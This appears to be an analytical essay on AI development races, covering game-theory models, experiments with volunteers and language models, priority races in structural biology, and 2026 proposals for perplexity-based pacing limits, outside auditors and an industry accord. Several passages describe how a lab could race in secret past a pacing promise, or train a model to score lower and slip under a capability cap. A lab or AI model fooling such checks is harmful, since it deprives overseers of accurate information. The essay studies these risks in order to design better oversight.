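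A new competitor has two effects on a racer considering more risk. The extra risk is less likely to change who wins, because there are more rivals to beat, and this makes the racer more careful. But the racer's expected share of the prize, π/n, is also smaller, so it has less to lose in a disaster. When π is small, the racer mainly cares about its own survival, which is worth the same however many rivals it has, so the first effect is stronger. When π is large, a disaster would mostly destroy the racer's expected share of the prize, which shrinks as the field grows, so the second effect matters more.

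The table shows the chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium when m is 4, again assuming that danger rises in proportion to recklessness.

| Value of winning (π) | 2 racers | 3 racers | 5 racers | 10 racers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 3 | 55% | 57% | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 63% | 67% | 68% | 64% |
| 100 | 66% | 72% | 75% | 77% |

The most dangerous number of racers rises with the prize. It is two when π is below 1, three when π is between 1 and 5, four when π is between 5 and 11, and so on. Adding racers beyond that number makes everyone more careful again. In the table, the danger varies far more with the prize than with the number of racers, which makes only a modest difference for most prizes.

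Polborn considers a π below 1 a mild assumption, because almost everyone would refuse an even gamble between a prize and death. This argument is persuasive for a person who expects to die in the disaster, but less so for a company that counts only its profits, as Gan's labs do. Their prize is three times the value of their business, so π is 3, and three labs are worse than two.

The pattern also appears in Gan's model. In a second version, each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, so the total grows as labs join. The contest's contribution to the hurdle then depends on the number of labs exactly as the temptation does in Polborn's condition, and it peaks at three labs. Individual labs can become more careful as the number grows beyond three, but the total danger still rises with every lab up to five, the largest number Gan tried, because a catastrophe could start at any of them. In Polborn's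 model, an additional racer adds no danger unless it is more reckless than all the others. His racers also have no budget to divide, so spreading resources over more of them cannot leave too little for safety, as it does in the 2026 paper.

A merger between two AI labs could make the race safer or more dangerous. It is likely to make the race safer if every frontier lab is a separate source of danger, or if safety work is short of money and computing power. Polborn's reason for preferring more competitors applies when one reckless lab is enough to endanger everyone and the people in charge fear disaster more than they want to win.

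The number of racers may matter less if they can watch each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, when each of two firms can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the level of capability at which a firm would choose to stop if its rival stood still. The argument extends to any number of firms. The last firm still going prefers to stop, so the one before it can stop knowing that the last will see this and stop too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

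## What experiments and past races show

Experiments can test what these models assume about how people respond to danger and to rivals. So can past races in fields that record who finished first and how good the work was. There is fairly strong evidence that rivals make people hurry, but much less on whether an unclear prize or finish line changes how much they hurry.

### A race with a hidden last round

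In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned the race that Han and colleagues had modeled in 2019 into a game for paid volunteers. Each volunteer ran an imaginary company against one other volunteer's. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice. Unsafe development also earned 2 or 2.4 units in that round, compared with 0.6 or 1 for safe development.

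The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Only a company that won or tied risked losing everything it had earned. If it had chosen unsafe development in every round, the probability of that loss was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. If it had done so in half the rounds, the probability was half as high. The table gives average earnings for companies that never change their approach, and the share of choices that were unsafe from the second round on.

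| Highest risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | People's unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, would affect how they played. The results supported neither. People chose unsafe development just as often at 90 percent as at 60, although two companies that always did so would earn about 7 units each instead of 59.

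The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing these results. People took more risks in it, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the comparison is weak because that group played later and 69 percent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of those who played the 60 percent version. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other differences, the level of risk had no statistically significant effect.

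The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. In the simplest regression that included it, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. Part of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs, since two people who both like to play unsafe will seem to be copying each other. The researchers had planned in advance to use a type of regression that allows for such differences. In that regression, the estimated effect fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

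The evidence that people took more risks when they fell behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The gap between the companies had a significant effect in only one of the four main regressions that included it, and only for rounds after both had played safe. In two of the others, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses of rivals' moves and race position, and they warn against treating the results as causal.

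The rules also gave people an unusually strong reason to rush. In a nine-round race against a company that always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent version, that move carries only a 10 percent risk of losing everything, and it raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99. The smallest lead also wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A company that finishes behind faces no danger however reckless it has been, so in the 90 percent version a company can earn more by deliberately staying half a step behind. These rules don't fit a race in which luck matters or one laboratory's disaster would hit everyone.

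The experiment cannot show whether hiding the finish made people rush, because every version had the same hidden last round and the same prize. The players knew the exact prize and the odds that any round would be the last, so they faced what economists call risk about the finish rather than ambiguity.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, compared these volunteers with seven language models playing the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Each model played both companies in 30 races. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models' rates were 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for three of Google's Gemini Flash models.

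The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table shows how often five of them chose unsafe development over ten races at each level of risk, alongside the volunteers' figures.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
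| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, almost always choosing unsafe development when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Human players showed no sign of this switch, although an evolutionary model of the game, like Han and colleagues' earlier one, predicts that unsafe play falls from 98 percent at the middle risk to 2 percent at the highest.

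GPT-5.4-nano made about as many unsafe choices as people did, but a rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move and did little to predict the model's. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in that respect but took far fewer risks. People also varied much more among themselves than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. The volunteers showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into one of two.

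Telling a model to play an executive with the greatest appetite for risk, instead of the smallest, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for gambles had almost no relation to how they played. Because an instruction is different from a personality trait, this doesn't show that the models have stronger attitudes to risk than people do. It does mean that researchers can get nearly any amount of recklessness in a simulated race by changing the prompt.

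It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension thoroughly in only one model, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and expected earnings only 17 percent. Its decisions also depended on which letter stood for the safe choice. Changing the story around the game affected them only when P meant safe, not when Q did.

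In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano without special instructions played unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was in front. When told to accept more risk, it played unsafe more often in front than in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest that this is because companies that often play unsafe tend to get ahead, so leaders can look reckless even if leading has no effect on them. The human data have the same problem, which could explain why the effect of falling behind was so unstable among the volunteers. To find out how falling behind affects people, an experimenter would have to put some of them behind at random.

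These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments about AI races. They are also poor evidence of how AI companies behave, because those companies don't make decisions by having a model read a one-page set of rules.

### Unclear losses and unclear danger lines

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what players knew in experiments about avoiding a dangerous threshold, though there was no prize for coming first. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), players decided how much money to give up to keep their group from crossing the threshold, beyond which they would all lose heavily. When players knew where the threshold was, their groups nearly always avoided disaster, and knowing the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

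A simplified example shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Suppose each of ten players will lose 15 unless the group gives up at least 50 tokens, which cost 1 each. If the other nine have promised 45, the last player can avoid losing 15 by giving 5. The decision is the same if the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 20, because the average is still 15.

If the loss is known but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 tokens, each token given lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.15 to the player who gives the token and 1.5 to the whole group. Since a token costs 1, the group would do best to give all 100, but no player has a selfish reason to give any.

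Giving can be worthwhile even if players don't know the threshold exactly. If it lies between 45 and 55, each token given within that range lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 1.5 to the giver. In this example, giving is worthwhile only if the range is less than 15 tokens wide. In a second study, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in how people played. Groups often avoided disaster when the uncertainty was small, and almost always failed when it was large. A modest improvement in knowledge might therefore achieve nothing if the range stays too wide.

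If racers know exactly where a danger line or finish line is, a single step can decide the outcome, and if they don't, each step matters only a little. A clear danger line discourages the decisive step because it would ruin the racer that takes it, while a clear finish line encourages that step because it would win the prize. Barrett and Dannenberg's results therefore give no reason to think that an unclear finish makes racers rush. If the same logic applies, making the finish less clear should slow them down, much as luck does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

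The results are a bigger problem for the view that fear of a shared disaster will restrain racers wherever the finish line is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves along the danger line because both know where it is. If AI laboratories are very unsure how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous, each may reasonably think that its own next step adds only a little to the risk, and fear of disaster may then restrain them much less. But the players in these experiments gave up money and could not gain by getting ahead of each other, so the experiments do not show how a prize would affect this loss of restraint.

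### How biologists race

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Nearly all of them deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records dates and scores how well each proposed shape fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to measure the quality of the scientists' work separately from its importance.

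"Race to the Bottom", Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's study of competition in structural biology, measures a protein's importance by predicting how many citations its structure would get, using only information available before work on the structure began. Teams working on proteins near the top of this ranking were more likely to be in a race than teams working on proteins near the bottom. They also finished more than two months sooner, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

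Important proteins may also be harder to work on. To allow for this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups assigned to map a wide variety of proteins, which published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty alone explained the poor quality of work on important proteins, quality should have fallen just as steeply with importance in these groups, but it fell less than half as steeply. From this comparison, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortens work on an important protein by more than four months, from about 1.8 years, and lowers the quality of the structure by 0.4 standard deviations. The comparison is imperfect because these groups tended to pick simpler proteins, but they may also have felt some competition, which would make the estimate too low.

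A randomized survey supports this explanation. Hill and Stein told some structural biologists to imagine that they almost certainly had a rival on a project, and others that they almost certainly did not. Those with a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without. They also planned slightly fewer checks, by 3.4 percent on an index of six. Their planned time fell by far more than their planned care, perhaps because they would work harder, or because people don't like to admit to cutting corners. Only 309 of the roughly 3,000 biologists contacted completed the survey, but 8,237 researchers, most from other sciences, gave broadly similar answers.

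This race had a fairly clear prize and finish line. Biologists know which protein structures nobody has solved, largely agree on which ones matter, and can tell when a team has finished. Hill and Stein point out that valuable projects attract crowds only if researchers agree on which projects are valuable, and that such agreement is less likely in fields where people are looking for new lines of research. In the survey, telling biologists that their project would probably reach a top journal raised their estimate of the chance that they had a rival from 57 to 72 percent. The effect was smaller in the other fields.

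This comparison across fields is the closest these studies come to testing the effect of an unclear prize. It suggests that when researchers disagree about which goals are worth pursuing, they spread out and have fewer direct rivals. The evidence is weak because fields differ in many other ways. Researchers in every field also said they would hurry once they thought they had a rival, so an unclear prize may reduce the number of rivals without making researchers less likely to rush when they think they have one.

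Biologists can also repair their mistakes. Later teams improved many of the rushed structures and recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, although the first improvement took about three years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. People might be more careful if they could not undo a mistake, so these figures are a poor guide to how much danger an AI laboratory would accept.

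### How bad it is to come second

In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured what the losers of these races lose. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams deposited the same structure before knowing of each other's deposits. Since the losing team had already finished, it would probably have been first if its rival hadn't existed.

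The second team's paper got 21 percent fewer citations than the winner's, so the losers received about 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations. Economists' models often assume that losers get nothing. Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen if a rival published first. The last column of the table covers the races most like the one in the survey, in which a team loses early in the publication process to a paper in a leading journal.

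| | Scientists' estimate | All structures | Most similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

Scientists therefore greatly overestimate both how likely they are to lose and how much losing costs. The model in *Race to the Bottom* shows why this matters. A scientist who works for longer produces better work but is less likely to finish first. Let p be the chance of finishing first, and let a and b be the rewards for first and second place. The scientist should stop when the proportional gain in quality from another month has fallen to

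r + (fall in p) × (a − b) / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

where r is the monthly discount rate. As in the earlier rule for choosing a safety level, only the relative gap between the two rewards matters, so a more valuable project shortens the work only by attracting more rivals.

Suppose the scientist has an even chance of winning and cares only about citations. If the winner gets 100 citations and the loser 79, the fraction is 21/89.5, or 0.23. If the scientist believes the loser will get only 41, the fraction is 59/70.5, or 0.84. The mistaken belief makes fear of a rival 3.6 times as strong a reason to stop early. Overestimating the chance that a rival exists also strengthens this reason.

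The same mistake would be dangerous in a race that could end in disaster. If citations were all that mattered, penalties of 21 and 59 percent would correspond to enmities of 0.21 and 0.59. In the earlier example of two equal racers with a decisiveness of 10, the safety level would be 0.95 at the lower enmity and 0.34 at the higher one. Racers who exaggerate what the winner gains over the runner-up would therefore give up most of their safety for an advantage much smaller than they think.

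Some of the scientists' fear is reasonable. Losing a race also lowers citations to a scientist's future work by about 20 percent, and by 34 percent for newcomers, so the harm of coming second extends beyond one paper. The archive may also miss rivals whose work overlaps in less obvious ways. Hill and Stein did not test whether the most pessimistic scientists rush the most. Still, biologists had decades of published races to learn from and were badly wrong about the rewards. AI companies have no comparable record, so they could easily be wrong too, though these studies don't show that they would be wrong in the same direction.

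Second place was also worth more when the race was close. Teams that published within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those that published about eight months later lost around half. Teams partly choose how long to take after losing, so the delay may not explain all of the loss. A tiny lead was therefore worth very little, unlike in the volunteers' game, where half a step could win everything. When a little-known laboratory beat a famous one, it still received only 46 percent of their combined citations.

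Teams that learned before finishing that they had been beaten kept working, and spent an average of 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams beaten after finishing. They tended to add more proteins to their papers, study what the proteins do, and use the winner's structure. The losers of an AI race might also benefit from copying the winner's work.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied how clear the prize or the finish line was while keeping everything else the same. A modified version of Fernández Domingos and Han's game could vary each separately.

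To test how an ambiguous finish line affects safety investment, an experimenter could tell some pairs that the race will last 5 rounds and others that it will last 13. A third group would know that the two lengths are equally likely, and a fourth would know only that the race will be one of the two. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of ambiguity from that of risk. The payoffs would also have to change, because unsafe development currently earns more in every round, so players have no reason to be careful even in a very long race. A better version would let careful companies earn more from ordinary sales, as they can in Han and colleagues' model.

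To test the effect of uncertainty about the prize, the experimenter could keep the race length fixed and vary what players know about the gap between the first and second prizes. One group would know that the gap is 70, a second would know that it is equally likely to be 40 or 100, and a third would know those two values but not the odds. If racers respond only to the average, the first two groups should behave alike. In every group, the chance of winning should rise gradually with a player's lead, so that one unsafe move cannot secure the whole prize. Running the game both with a setback that hits only one company and with a disaster that hits both would show whether shared danger changes the results.

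The experiment would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the lowest-risk version and the other two in the July study. It would need more if partners strongly influence each other. The July study had between 97 and 136 people in each group.

The most informative comparison would be between pairs who know the length of the race and pairs who don't. If the pairs who don't know took nearly as many risks as those facing 5 rounds, even though their race might well last 13, the mere possibility of an early finish would be enough to make people rush. If they played as carefully as the pairs facing 13 rounds, that would be the first direct support from human behavior for the reassuring view.

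## Whether better information and an agreed measure would make labs safer

Outside an experiment, racers can change how much they know about each other. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal measurements of a kind that AI labs rarely share, hoping to make it easier to pace development. Models of races differ on whether such openness helps. In some, racers cut corners when they learn that a rival is close, while in others they hold back only if each can see that its rivals are holding back too.

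### Learning how close the race is

Armstrong and colleagues solved their model for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows all of them. In the first case, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25 percent.

A team that knows its own capability, x, chooses

s = x / (e·n − e + 1)

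with a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and n the number of teams. Here that is simply half its capability. The strongest possible team takes a safety level of 0.75, no better than in complete ignorance, and every weaker team takes less. A weak team risks little by being careless, because it will probably lose anyway. The stronger teams' extra care also bunches the scores into half their former range, so a little more speed overtakes twice as many possible rivals. The winner's safety averages 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

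If both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to worry only about being overtaken. Suppose it is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The other team can then win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it will, because a 20 percent chance of success is better than losing. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, so that its rival could win only by taking no precautions. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. In one in nine races the lead is large enough for full safety, but in about one in eight it is below 0.1 and disaster is at least 90 percent likely. Averaged over all leads, the risk of disaster is 52 percent.

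The table applies the same formulas to other values of enmity and μ.

| Enmity | μ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Private and public knowledge can rank in either order, but when capability matters a lot (a high μ), public knowledge is clearly worse. With private knowledge, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means that both teams were weak. With public knowledge, the winner can be dangerous even when both teams are strong, if they are close in capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should mostly keep such information to themselves, but add that secrecy could damage the trust needed for an agreement.

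These results depend on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck overturn a lead, and they find that public knowledge of where rivals stand has two opposing effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect is stronger only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck rarely overturns a lead. Otherwise, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

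Both effects appear in a simple version of their model with an enmity of 1. In this version, each state's safety level is 1 divided by the product of m and its rival's chance of winning, again capped at 1. The table gives the risk of disaster when μ is 1, so the largest possible gap is 1 and the average gap is a third.

| Decisiveness (m) | No capability known | Known to be equal | Known gap of 1/3 | Known gap of 1 |
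|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 45% | 15% |
| 10 | 42% | 80% | 69% | 18% |

Learning that the gap is large makes the race safer, but large gaps are uncommon, so complete ignorance still looks better on average in this example. AI labs can't really choose ignorance, though, because they constantly test their own models and know their capabilities quite well. They can choose whether to keep that knowledge private or make it public, so the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues matters more to them than the advantage of ignorance.

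Better information might have slowed the race to build the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

### Watching a rival and responding

Fudenberg and Koh view openness much more favorably. In the main version of their model, two firms can pace themselves along the danger line because each sees immediately if the other speeds up. In another version, each firm sees its rival's AI model only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret until its first faster model comes out. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead the rival can never close.

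Let L be the lag, and suppose that the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as either firm crosses the danger line. Per unit of current profit, racing in secret is worth

(1 − w)/a + w/b, where w = exp(−a·L)

Here 1/a is the value of cheating if the rival never notices, and 1/b is its value if the rival notices at once. In the paper's main example, a is 1.5 plus the hazard, b is 2 plus the hazard, and honest pacing is worth 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if it never does. The weight w falls as the lag grows, so beyond some lag cheating is worth more than honest pacing.

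If the model's unit of time is a decade, as before, the longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing is as follows.

| Hazard beyond the danger line | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing fails even without a lag |
| 6% a year | 10.5 months |
| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore matters only when the danger is in the middle of the range. If the danger is low, the firms race however much they can see of each other, and if it is high enough, neither has reason to cross the line even when it cannot see the other. The lags look long partly because racing raises a firm's profits by only about 20 percent a year in this example. If everything happened ten times as fast, the 10.5-month lag would shrink to about one month. Openness also makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it, because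 both firms racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

The models reach different conclusions about openness largely because racers can act on what they learn in different ways. Armstrong's teams and Emery-Xu's states choose a safety level once, so a racer that finds out its rival is close can use the knowledge only to decide how much risk to take, and nobody can punish it for cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose again at every moment, so a firm that expects its rival to see what it does also expects the rival to respond. Racers also learn different things. In the one-off models they learn about capability, which is fixed and indicates how close the contest is, while in the repeated model a firm learns whether its rival has kept to the agreed speed.

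AI labs fit the repeated model better because they release new systems every few months and watch each other closely. But a lab that publishes its progress to prove that it is pacing itself can also show its rivals how far they have to catch up.

An outside inspector could in principle separate the two. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside a lab, and name METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They would monitor how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power.

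An early attempt shows how hard the separation is. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually good access and could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. An agreement on pace could still work, since a rival needs to know whether a lab has kept its promise, not what methods it uses. But the rival would have to trust the inspector's conclusions, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

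### Perplexity as a common measure

An agreement on pace also needs something to measure. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, and lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

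Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Labs measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to make these predictions. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, tested on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

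Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One milestone might be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

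At the recent pace, a model would pass through that whole window in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the old pace. An error of 0.01 in measuring a model now equals more than three weeks of progress. If a lab disclosed its figure only on releasing a model, three months after training it, the lab could be 0.04 past a limit, twice the width of the window, before any rival found out. A limit of this kind would therefore need the prompt disclosure that Fudenberg and Koh call for.

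OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

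### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve and welcomed the exchange, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main complaint is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

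The table gives his examples, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is an index of overall capability.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

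A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. These are old models, and the examples were presumably chosen to make the point, but they show that ranking two models by loss can put them in the wrong order.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much this matters for models that anyone can download. Among those whose base models had the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same were true of the leading labs, a permanent cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to those labs, and progress under a cap could well be faster than it suggests, because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put everything into the other methods.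 Kaplan also objects that a cap would push development towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

He also argues that a lab could raise or lower a model's score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Labs usually have reason to make their models look better than they are, but a cap would give them reason to make the models look worse. For example, a lab could stay under a limit based on a test like OpenAI's by training its model on less code.

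The labs' loss figures are not yet comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models each have a total loss of 1 per word, but one uses 1.25 tokens per word and the other 1.6, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63, and only the second appears to have passed Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would fix this. But each lab also tests on its own data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that outsiders can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A common limit would need a common test, probably held by somebody other than the labs.

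Perplexity can still be useful despite these problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several. Both companies take a similar position. Pachocki wrote of perplexity and other measurements, and Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, how well models evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

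### A limit or a target

An agreed measure could restrain labs by giving them a clear place to stop, as a known threshold did for the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. But Pachocki expects transformative capabilities to arrive in the same window where he thinks labs need new safeguards. A lab that wants those capabilities first could treat 0.70 as a finish line, and it would know roughly how far it had left to go.

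Which of these happens probably depends on what a lab gains by reaching the limit first. If every lab has to wait there until all of them can monitor their models better, the first to arrive has the best product for only a few months before its rivals catch up, which is a weak reason to rush. But if the first to arrive can keep improving its model by reinforcement learning while its rivals are still approaching the limit, a head start is worth nearly as much as it would be without the limit. So the gap that Kaplan found in the measure also affects how hard labs would race towards the limit.

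A limit that works would bring the labs level, and they would all know it. In the one-off models, this is the most dangerous position when small leads are decisive, and labs would return to it every time a limit was lifted. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, level firms can keep pacing if the danger is great enough and each sees the other's speed. An agreed measure is therefore more likely to help if labs agree on the next limit, and how to check it, before lifting the last one. Publishing the figures without an agreement seems the worst option in theory, because labs would learn how close the race is but have no promise to enforce.

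That may be too pessimistic about what has happened so far. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and said he was responding in kind. Labs that reciprocate openness are at least behaving like players in a repeated game, though a lab gives up much less by sharing a loss curve than by surrendering its lead.

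### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to set up four controls: monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

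Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from finishing early. Racing labs would also use part of any benefit from the audits to go faster, as they do with a larger safety budget. If audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and labs kept the same speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

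He also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would collapse because each lab would gain by breaking it. This conclusion is weaker, because labs in his model set their speed only once and so cannot respond when a rival breaks the pledge. Labs that could see a rival speed up, and respond, might keep the same pledge for the reasons Fudenberg and Koh give.

The accord, which no Chinese company signed, does little to let companies see how fast the others are moving. They do not have to publish their audit results, and the audits cover safety controls, not speed. The accord does give each company an outside auditor and establish a regular meeting, both of which an agreement on pace would need. However, competitors who meet to agree on how fast to develop their products may face antitrust challenges. The signatories could also have the auditors report each lab's research share.

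### What Anthropic's delay reveals

On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

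Delaying one part of the work by more than forty days gains only two or three days where it matters. Continued research at Anthropic and uninterrupted work elsewhere would both help explain why the effect is so small.

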